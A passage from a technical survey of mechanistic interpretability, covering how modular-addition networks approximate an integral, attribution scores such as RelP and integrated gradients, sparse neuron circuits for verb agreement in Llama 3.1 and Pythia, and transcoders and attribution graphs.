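The areas add up to 0.641, about 7% above the exact value of ⅔ × 0.901 = 0.601. The same calculation gives 0.39 for answer 1, 0.41 for answer 3 and negative numbers for the rest, so the network correctly chooses 2. Two of the three active neurons lower the score of the correct answer. Neither makes sense as a detector for something in the input, but both contribute correctly as samples of a curve.

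### How closely the trained neurons fit

In the main model, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations and more than 98% in their output weights. The relation ψ = 2φ holds with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12.

Yip and colleagues also describe the phases as roughly uniform, but the evidence for this is weaker. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049, which is close to what random phases would give. The approximation error is more convincing because it is only 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, whereas the same number of random phases with equal widths would typically give an error of about 25%. The trained widths and phases must therefore fit together much better than chance.

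Of 151 models trained from different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. These 100 models used 358 frequencies between them. For 82% of those frequencies, the approximation errors were all below 0.1, compared with 0.85 for always predicting zero.

### Error bounds as a measure of explanation

Measuring the approximation error directly requires running through every input, which one could do without understanding the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Researchers use their explanation to prove a guarantee about the model, assuming the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. They then check how tight the guarantee is and how much computation the proof needs.

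They tried this on attention-only transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took about 2^47 operations and gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof based on path expansion took 2^25 operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relied on more details of the mechanism took 2^21 operations but guaranteed only 70.2%, because its description of those details was not exactly right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses such proofs to choose between rival explanations of group-operation networks, and reports that its own explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds.

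An MLP makes such proofs harder because path expansion no longer splits the model into parts that can be checked separately. The integral provides another way to prove a bound. The curve that the rectangles approximate never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from the phase where a neuron samples it, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences across all rectangles, and allowing for the small discrepancies between ψ and 2φ, gives a single error bound that holds for every input.

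| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

An error limit below 100% is informative, because ignoring the neurons and always predicting zero gives an error of 100%. The time needed to compute the limit grows with the number of neurons plus p. Running the MLP on every input takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. With 3,481 inputs and 65,536 weights in each of the MLP's matrices, that is about 228 million multiplications per matrix, whereas the proof goes through the weights only once.

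The guaranteed limits are still more than ten times the actual errors. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and much of the resulting error cancels. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this cancellation in an efficient proof, so by their own standard they don't completely understand how the network does the integration.

### What the integral leaves out

The bound covers only the main frequency of each neuron, not the whole logit. The integral predicts the Pizza formula, but the Clock formula fits the main model's logits better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86.

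To find out why, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into two parts, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The absolute-value part alone follows the Pizza formula with an R² of 0.99, so the difference comes from the linear part. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Through the linear part, this wave adds a term for a and a term for b to the logit of c, in proportion to

−cos(ωc − 2ωa) − cos(ωc − 2ωb) = −2 cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

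When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near zero and the Pizza algorithm barely distinguishes between the answers. But cos(ω(a − b)) is then close to −1, so the extra term compensates by raising the correct answer's logit. Path expansion handles this correction easily because the correction is a sum of separate contributions from the two inputs.

A complete proof would also have to bound the contributions of the biases and of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Yip and colleagues leave this to future work. Their account doesn't cover Nanda and colleagues' original model, in which attention varies with the input and does part of the multiplication.

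### Later work

He, Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to a ReLU network without attention in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), and found the same doubled phases. They tested more directly whether the phases are balanced by averaging the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the neurons of one frequency. All the averages were close to zero, so the unwanted waves cancel. They describe the result as a majority vote among noisy neurons. Their proofs mainly concern neurons that square their input, for which *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already given an explicit solution.

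If a network has separate input weights for a and b, a neuron can have two input phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, ReLU neurons with random phases still produce the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found this phase rule in trained networks of the same kind, but with input weights close to square waves instead of cosines. With 64 neurons, a network built by hand from square-wave inputs and cosine outputs got 44% of sums right, compared with 37% for one built entirely from cosines. With 512 neurons, both were almost perfect. The exact formula for a neuron therefore depends on details of the architecture.

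*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza circuits are both versions of a single procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This account describes the circuits at a higher level than the arithmetic of individual neurons.

### Conditions that language models lack

The integral works because a single number, the phase, describes each neuron in a group. Neurons with similar phases behave similarly, so a smooth curve can approximate more than a hundred separate units. Nothing suggests that a typical language model's neurons can be ordered this way. For example, no parameter like phase connects a neuron that responds to "Golden Gate" to others with slightly different responses. The modular addition models also have many more neurons than they need, with 512 for only four frequencies. If language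 models rely on superposition, they instead have more features to represent than neurons.

These transformers have only one MLP layer, so errors in its explanation go straight to the logits. In a deeper model, those errors would pass through more layers first. Gross and colleagues found, in models without MLPs, that worst-case errors can compound across components until a guarantee is useless, even when the actual errors are small.

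The researchers also knew what the network was supposed to compute, so they could look for cos(ω(a + b − c)) in the logits and check the result on all 3,481 inputs. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a formula for the correct output, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token inputs.

Even under these favourable conditions, Yip and colleagues say the work is highly labour intensive and needs automated tools to be practical. They expect the method to be most useful for networks trained on problems where waves play a large role, such as signal processing.

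## Tracing circuits through individual neurons

A researcher can look for the few neurons that matter to one behaviour in a language model, even if the model's neurons don't share a formula as those in the modular addition networks do. Path expansion connects each neuron to the pre-activations in the next MLP layer, so the remaining step is to pass credit for a prediction back through each neuron's nonlinear function.

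### Gradient times activation

The most direct measure of a neuron's importance is activation patching, which replaces the neuron's activation on one prompt with its value on another and records how much the output changes. For example, the output measured on "The key to the cabinet" can be m, the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", with the replacement activation taken from "The keys to the cabinet". Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, so testing every neuron this way would take 458,752 runs for each token position.

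Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. If a neuron's activation is v on the original prompt and v′ on the other, its score is

(v − v′) ∂m/∂v,

where ∂m/∂v is the slope of m at the original prompt. Without a second prompt, researchers can set v′ to zero, and the score becomes activation times gradient.

The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas patching often makes large ones. Suppose a neuron's main role is to keep a later neuron switched off. Weakening its signal slightly would leave the later neuron off, so the gradient is close to zero, but removing the signal would switch the later neuron on. Similarly, when a softmax already gives nearly all its weight to one position, the gradient can be close to zero even if a large change would have an effect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identify two classes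 of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes along the line from v′ to v:

(v − v′) (1/n) Σ_i ∂m/∂v, with each slope taken at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′) for i = 1, …, n.

If only one neuron moves along the line and the steps are small enough, the result equals the effect that patching would measure. But this takes n gradient calculations for every neuron, which is more work than patching. Moving many neurons together makes the method practical, but each score then also depends on how the other neurons change.

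Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single gradient calculation but change the function whose gradient they take. RelP is short for relevance patching. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides an output among the units of each earlier layer in turn while keeping the total the same. The score is

(v − v′) ∂m_R/∂v,

where m_R is the value of m in a simplified model. This model treats each attention pattern, each normalization divisor and each GELU or SiLU multiplier as a constant, fixed at its value on the original prompt.

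These are nearly the constants that Golden fixes to make a whole transformer linear, but in gated layers Golden fixes the entire gate σ(g), while RelP fixes only the ratio σ(g)/g. Under RelP, the activation is then a constant times gu, whose gradient assigns twice the right total credit, so RelP halves the gradient. This splits the interaction equally between the two paths, much as integrated gradients does. Without the halving, credit would double at every gated layer, and a path through ten such layers would get 1,024 times the right credit.

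### The three scores on one example

Suppose a neuron has an activation A of 2 when the subject is singular and 0 when it is plural. It feeds two later GELU neurons. The first has pre-activation A and promotes "is", and the second has pre-activation 1 − 2A and promotes "are", so that

m = GELU(A) − GELU(1 − 2A).

On the singular prompt, the pre-activations are 2 and −3, so the first neuron switches the "is" neuron on and keeps the "are" neuron off.

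| Score for the first neuron | Through the "is" neuron | Through the "are" neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect (activation patching) | 1.95 | 0.85 | 2.80 |
| Gradient | 2.17 | −0.05 | 2.12 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 2.01 | 0.63 | 2.64 |
| RelP | 1.95 | 0.01 | 1.96 |

RelP is exact for the "is" neuron because A is that neuron's only input, and the line through the origin with slope 0.977 passes through its output. For the "are" neuron, RelP is no better than the gradient because GELU's multiplier and derivative are both close to zero at −3. Integrated gradients captures most of this effect because its path includes values of A at which the "are" neuron is on. With more steps, its total would approach 2.80.

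The gradient and RelP scores also depend on which prompt comes first. When the plural prompt comes first, the gradient gives an effect of 5.33 and RelP 4.37, though the actual effect is still 2.80.

RelP's advantage is clearer in deep networks, where errors from normalization and many curved functions accumulate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This comparison scored whole MLP outputs at each position, not single neurons, and a method with a high correlation across components can still misjudge individual ones.

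RelP showed no gain over a plain gradient method for Llama 3.1 on a benchmark whose circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Both methods had an average error of 0.08.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these scores to test whether circuits made of neurons have to be large. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the circuit and 40 to test it.

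The circuit consists of the k highest-scoring nodes, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. To test a circuit C, they replaced every node outside it with its average activation and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the full model's logit difference and m(∅) is the difference with every node averaged. They then did the reverse, averaging the circuit's nodes and leaving the others alone, and called the same ratio completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

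Arora and colleagues compared neurons, as circuit nodes, with coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and with features from sparse autoencoders trained on each of those. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, this last difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and Arora and colleagues estimated that roughly 100 were needed to control the behaviour. RelP needed one gradient calculation, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons also did well in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

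The researchers left the attention layers running normally while they averaged neurons. The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit was measured the opposite way, with every MLP left running. The result therefore shows that few neurons are necessary when attention is intact, but it doesn't explain where the heads attend.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. To score the connection from neuron s to neuron t, Arora and colleagues multiplied s's activation by the slope of t's activation in the simplified model. They got the best results by blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between, which restricted the score to direct connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, and a diagram with about 100 connections per neuron is too dense to follow.

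### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To see whether such circuits are also meaningful, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the same kind of question, and found features for Texas, an intermediate step the model never writes out.

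RelP selected 257 neurons in Llama whose scores were at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these by hand, using descriptions that another language model had written for each neuron. The 23 formed six groups that match the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in line with their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer. For most questions in a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

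These tests are good evidence that the "Texas" and "say a capital" neurons play the roles their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that the diagram explains the answer, because it omits more than nine tenths of the neurons that RelP selected. The researchers knew which groups to look for, and they chose one steering factor per group from a wide range. They had also removed 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced. Those neurons may have little to do with Texas, but the model could still depend on them.

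### The case for neurons

Since 2020, Olah, Elhage and others have argued that neurons are a poor unit for circuits because they are often polysemantic. Arora and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because much recent work used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as "neurons". Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, so they lack the privileged basis that neuron activations have.

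Neurons also have the practical advantage of already being part of the model. Autoencoder features only approximate the activations they describe, so a circuit built from them needs extra nodes for the error, and nobody knows how to interpret those nodes. A circuit of neurons has no such error. Arora and colleagues also suggest that gated layers and mixtures of experts may favour sparse use of neurons, but they did not test this.

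The agreement experiment undermines the assumption that a circuit of neurons must be too large to study. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically. The experiment doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron in a sparse circuit can be essential to verb agreement while also taking part in many other tasks.

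### An agreement circuit in Pythia-1b

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reduced the circuit for verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. They studied Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with 8,192 ungated GELU neurons each. They used phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", after which the verb must agree with the first noun.

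They first ranked neurons by RelP on 400 pairs of sentences and used the ranking only to pick candidates. They then added a few neurons that a separate search had linked to grammatical number, which brought the set to 21. Finally, they removed three neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal mattered least.

They tested the final circuit on 192 new pairs by changing its activations in the original model. Their measure was the agreement gap, the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages lowered the gap to 0.76, and the share lost is its necessity:

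(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%.

Replacing them with values from the sentence with the other grammatical number changed the gap to −2.29. Changing the subject itself gives −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond to plural nouns. One has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and other words. The attention head, in layer 13, carries this information to the end of the phrase. There, three neurons promote the correct verb form and five suppress it. Averaging those five widens the agreement gap by 25%.

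The head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, so the scores of 78% and 83% are not mainly evidence about the neurons. In a more informative test, Yao and colleagues intervened only on neurons at the subject and needed about 31 of the highest-ranked ones to reach 50% on both measures. The circuit also leaves out the first MLP layer, because averaging that layer's output at the subject badly damaged predictions. Yao and colleagues think this layer may construct the information about number, in which case the circuit explains how that information travels but not how it arises.

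Because neurons exist throughout training, Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit as it developed. After 2,000 training steps, the model got 99% of the pairs right, but reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 subject neurons. By step 143,000, it took only 31, and accuracy had changed little.

### How far to trust the rankings

Yao and colleagues repeated their RelP ranking using integrated gradients with eight steps. The two top-50 lists shared 44 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both. RelP took about 40 seconds for each token position, and integrated gradients took about two minutes.

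Agreement was weaker among lower-ranked neurons. Yao and colleagues had blocked gradients from passing through other MLP layers, so a neuron's score excluded effects relayed by later neurons. Removing this restriction preserved 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly for circuits that include weaker neurons.

Every credit rule here is an approximation, so both groups test the selected neurons in the unmodified model. These tests can expose neurons that rank highly but have no effect. They can also show that a circuit lacks important neurons, because it will score poorly, but they don't identify which neurons the ranking missed. An effect like that of the "are" neuron in the earlier example could go unnoticed, because that neuron matters by staying off.

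### Other sentences and other tasks

A circuit found on one template might describe only that template. Yao and colleagues tested theirs on sentences with relative clauses, where its sufficiency was 80% to 89%, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 82%. New subjects and verbs made almost no difference. But when they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. They suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may work only immediately after a noun phrase, in which case the model must use other neurons after an adverb.

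Another model's circuit may not be as small. In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, the number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures ranged from 6 to 255 at the end of training. The run with 255 had a sudden rise in loss late in training.

Verb agreement is also an unusually simple task, with a clear rule and two possible answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied RelP to neurons in a less clearly defined case, the signs of distress that Gemma 3 27B shows when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They found neurons related to apology and distress, but they had used a language model to select candidates related to those topics.

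### Neurons with several roles

Polysemantic neurons remain the most serious problem for this approach. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, tested how easily the examples that activate different neurons can be told apart. At the highest activations, neurons' examples were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder features. Across the full range of activations they were noticeably harder to tell apart, and a neuron's weaker activations fell into several distinct groups. A circuit can include neurons at any level of activation, so a label based on a neuron's strongest examples may not fit the prompt under study.

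Some specific concepts have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. In ordinary models, the example that most strongly activated the best candidate neuron almost never contained the phrase. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, that example contained the phrase for 20% of the phrases tested.

Arora and colleagues' study of addition shows that automatic descriptions of neurons can mislead. On 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, they found neurons in Llama whose RelP scores depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, yet its automatic description refers to the word "and" in lists. The description of another neuron, for sums ending in 7, mentions years such as 2017 and 1797. That neuron may have a single role that its description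 missed, detecting numbers that end in 7. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found none.

A researcher using a circuit to explain one task may need to know only a neuron's role in that task. To predict what happens when the neuron is edited, or when the model is given a different kind of prompt, the researcher also needs to know the neuron's other roles.

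## Transcoders: sparse replacements for MLP layers

A circuit of neurons is hard to interpret when each neuron has several roles. Researchers can instead train a substitute for the MLP layer, called a transcoder, whose units are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a much wider layer, with few units active at a time, that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then trace paths through the model between the transcoder's units.

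### Why features in activations are not enough

Sparse autoencoders also provide clearer units than neurons, but they describe the vector at one point in the model, not how the model computes the vector at the next point. Suppose one autoencoder finds a feature for Polish surnames in an MLP layer's input, and a second finds a feature in the layer's output. The surname feature usually shifts the pre-activations of many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. The strength of the connection between the two features therefore changes from token to token, as the layer's Jacobian does.

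*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this problem with a surname example. An experiment on one prompt may show that the surname feature helps activate the output feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would also help activate it, or whether the surname feature can be active while the output feature stays off. Averaging over many prompts shows how the features are connected in general, but not how much the connection matters on any one prompt.

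### Encoder, ReLU and decoder

A transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

where x is the MLP layer's input. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Feature s has an encoder vector e_s, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector d_s, which is a column of W_dec. This is the formula for a ReLU MLP layer, with encoder and decoder vectors in place of a neuron's input and output weights. The difference comes from the width and the training, which minimizes

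|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ_s z_s

over many tokens while the language model itself stays fixed. The first term penalizes errors in the output. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most activations to zero. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate output. An autoencoder can have exactly the same form, but it learns to reproduce its own input.

Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream, so a transcoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features in place of a layer's 3,072 neurons. The method also works on gated layers because training requires only the layer's inputs and outputs. Each transcoder feature still depends on only one linear projection of the stream.

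### Credit from one feature to another

Consider a feature t in a later layer. Its pre-activation is e_t·x + b_t, and x is the sum of everything that earlier components have written to the stream. If a transcoder replaces an earlier MLP layer, its part of that sum is Σ_s z_s d_s plus a constant. Its features therefore contribute

e_t · Σ_s z_s d_s = Σ_s z_s (d_s·e_t)

to the pre-activation of t. Each feature's contribution is a product of two numbers. The weights alone determine d_s·e_t, so it is the same for every prompt. Only the activation z_s depends on the input.

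Suppose that t responds to names in academic citations, and that a surname feature and a sports feature feed into it.

| | Fixed weight | Activation, prompt A | Contribution | Activation, prompt B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname feature | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Sports feature | −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bias | | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |
| Pre-activation of t | | | 0.5 | | −0.4 |

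On prompt A, t has an activation of 0.5. On prompt B it is off, although none of the weights have changed.

The same calculation works through attention heads if their attention patterns are fixed. When s is active at position j and t reads the stream at position i, a head contributes z_s A_ij (e_t·W_O W_V d_s). As with a neuron's input weights, multiplying e_t by W_E shows which tokens directly activate t. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could identify it as a detector of mainly Polish surnames without running any text through the model.

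These steps can be chained. ReLU leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged, so if features s and t are both active, a path from r through s to t contributes

z_r (d_r·e_s)(d_s·e_t).

This is a path expansion between features, and it continues to the logits through W_U. One nonlinear function remains at each feature and determines whether a path can pass. Neurons in a ReLU model also have fixed weights between them, but a transcoder may have only a few dozen features active at a given token, and each feature is more likely than a neuron to have a recognizable meaning.

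### First comparisons with autoencoders

Other researchers had already suggested the idea, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it in detail. They trained transcoders and autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, inserted them into the models and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens. For the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders in all three models. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have closed any gap.

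They also tried to interpret 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, which is too close to show that either kind is better. However, 16 of the autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

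In another test, they tried to work out what a feature does from its connections, without looking at text that activates it. One feature in GPT-2 small received input from earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### The greater-than circuit again

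Hanna and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's comparison of years to a few late MLP layers, but could not explain how the neurons in layer 10 activate for the right start years. Dunefsky and colleagues later replaced that MLP layer with a transcoder and ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

They looked at the features whose activations varied most across the prompts. For each, they used the fixed weights to calculate which two-digit numbers activate it through head 1 of layer 9, and which it promotes in the output. The most variable features respond to start years in a certain range, then raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Several such features with different ranges would together approximate greater-than. The weights supported this even without the prompts, since two-digit numbers were among the strongest inputs to these features in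 a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens.

Dunefsky and colleagues then kept only the k most variable features, or the k most variable neurons, and set the rest to zero. Features did better than neurons when fewer than 24 were kept. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally. They also reported results without that feature. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

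The comparison may exaggerate the advantage over neurons, because a neuron that varies a lot isn't necessarily important. Arora and colleagues later closed the gap between neurons and autoencoder features on verb agreement by using a better score.

### A linear bypass

If only k features are active, a transcoder acts locally as a matrix of rank at most k, so its output can change in at most k directions. An MLP layer with hundreds of active neurons has no such limit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear map that bypasses the features:

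f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so no separate sparsity penalty is needed. W_skip starts at zero, and training adjusts it together with the features. The bypass computes the part of the output that a single linear map can produce for every input, and the features compute the rest.

The table compares these skip transcoders with autoencoders, each with 32 active features. The loss increase results from inserting the substitute into the model. The detection score measures how accurately a language model can use a written description of a feature to tell which texts activate it.

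| Model | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49% | 0.43% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | 0.53% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

In Pythia-160M, a transcoder without the bypass increased the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the autoencoder did. The transcoder's detection score was 78.7%, so most of the gain in interpretability comes from the transcoder and most of the gain in accuracy comes from the bypass.

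Path expansion can continue through W_skip because W_skip is the same for every input. But W_skip adds another path through each layer, and it is a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits but did not test this, and they left the analysis of W_skip to future work.

### Features that write to many layers

Models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a circuit then contains a long chain of nearly identical features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

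ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m≤ℓ} W_dec^(m→ℓ) a_m,

where a_m holds the activations of the features at layer m. The features use JumpReLU, which outputs zero up to a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, and the average path length from a token to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps in the original model's computation.

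Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. These are the results for the largest ones:

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Error in predicted MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

A replacement model is the original model with transcoder features in place of all its MLP layers. The 18-layer model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those where the original was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%. Even so, that much disagreement means the replacement can't stand in for the original without a correction.

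### An exact copy for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization divisors, and hold these fixed. They also add back the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant. The local replacement model then has the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

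This match holds by construction, as it does for Golden's linear equivalents. Even a transcoder with random weights would achieve it, because the added constants would correct all its errors. The copy explains more when more of its output comes from its features rather than from those constants.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this copy affect one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

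a_s Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t,

where d_s,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. The matrix J_ℓ carries t's encoder vector back to layer ℓ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. This is the additive credit that the original MLP layers don't allow, but it holds only within the substitute and for one prompt.

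In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place, and these activate features for writing "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph omits because it treats attention patterns as fixed. When they reversed the sign of the "Digital" features in the original model, the features for writing "D" and "DA" weakened, as the graph predicts.

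### How much of the influence has an explanation

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by their influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, scale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1, multiply the weights along each path, and add up the results for all paths. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which removes about 90% of the nodes.

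Two scores based on the same calculation measure how much the errors leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from tokens and features rather than errors. It is more lenient because those features may partly depend on errors further back. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78.

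These are scores for a single prompt. They also don't distinguish positive from negative influences, so 0.61 doesn't mean the graph accounts for 61% of the logit.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

The fixed part of each connection could in principle be used to study circuits without choosing a prompt, but many of the largest fixed weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. With millions of features in one residual stream, some decoder and encoder vectors will overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that, in the 18-layer model, many of even the very largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its features occur together removes many of these accidental connections, but it also hides features that matter because they suppress others.

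The fixed weights are easier to interpret when limited to features that are active on one kind of problem. For example, in sums of two numbers below 100, features that make Haiku write a number ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

The "6 + 9" features are necessary because each feature applies only one nonlinear function. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its pre-activation is one contribution from each number plus a constant, so its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Since the first two are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. A general detector for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate layer of features for specific combinations.

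### Planning in Qwen 3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used attribution graphs to test whether models choose a word before they write it. They compared five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate 163,840-feature transcoder for each layer. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the word after that will be "accountant".

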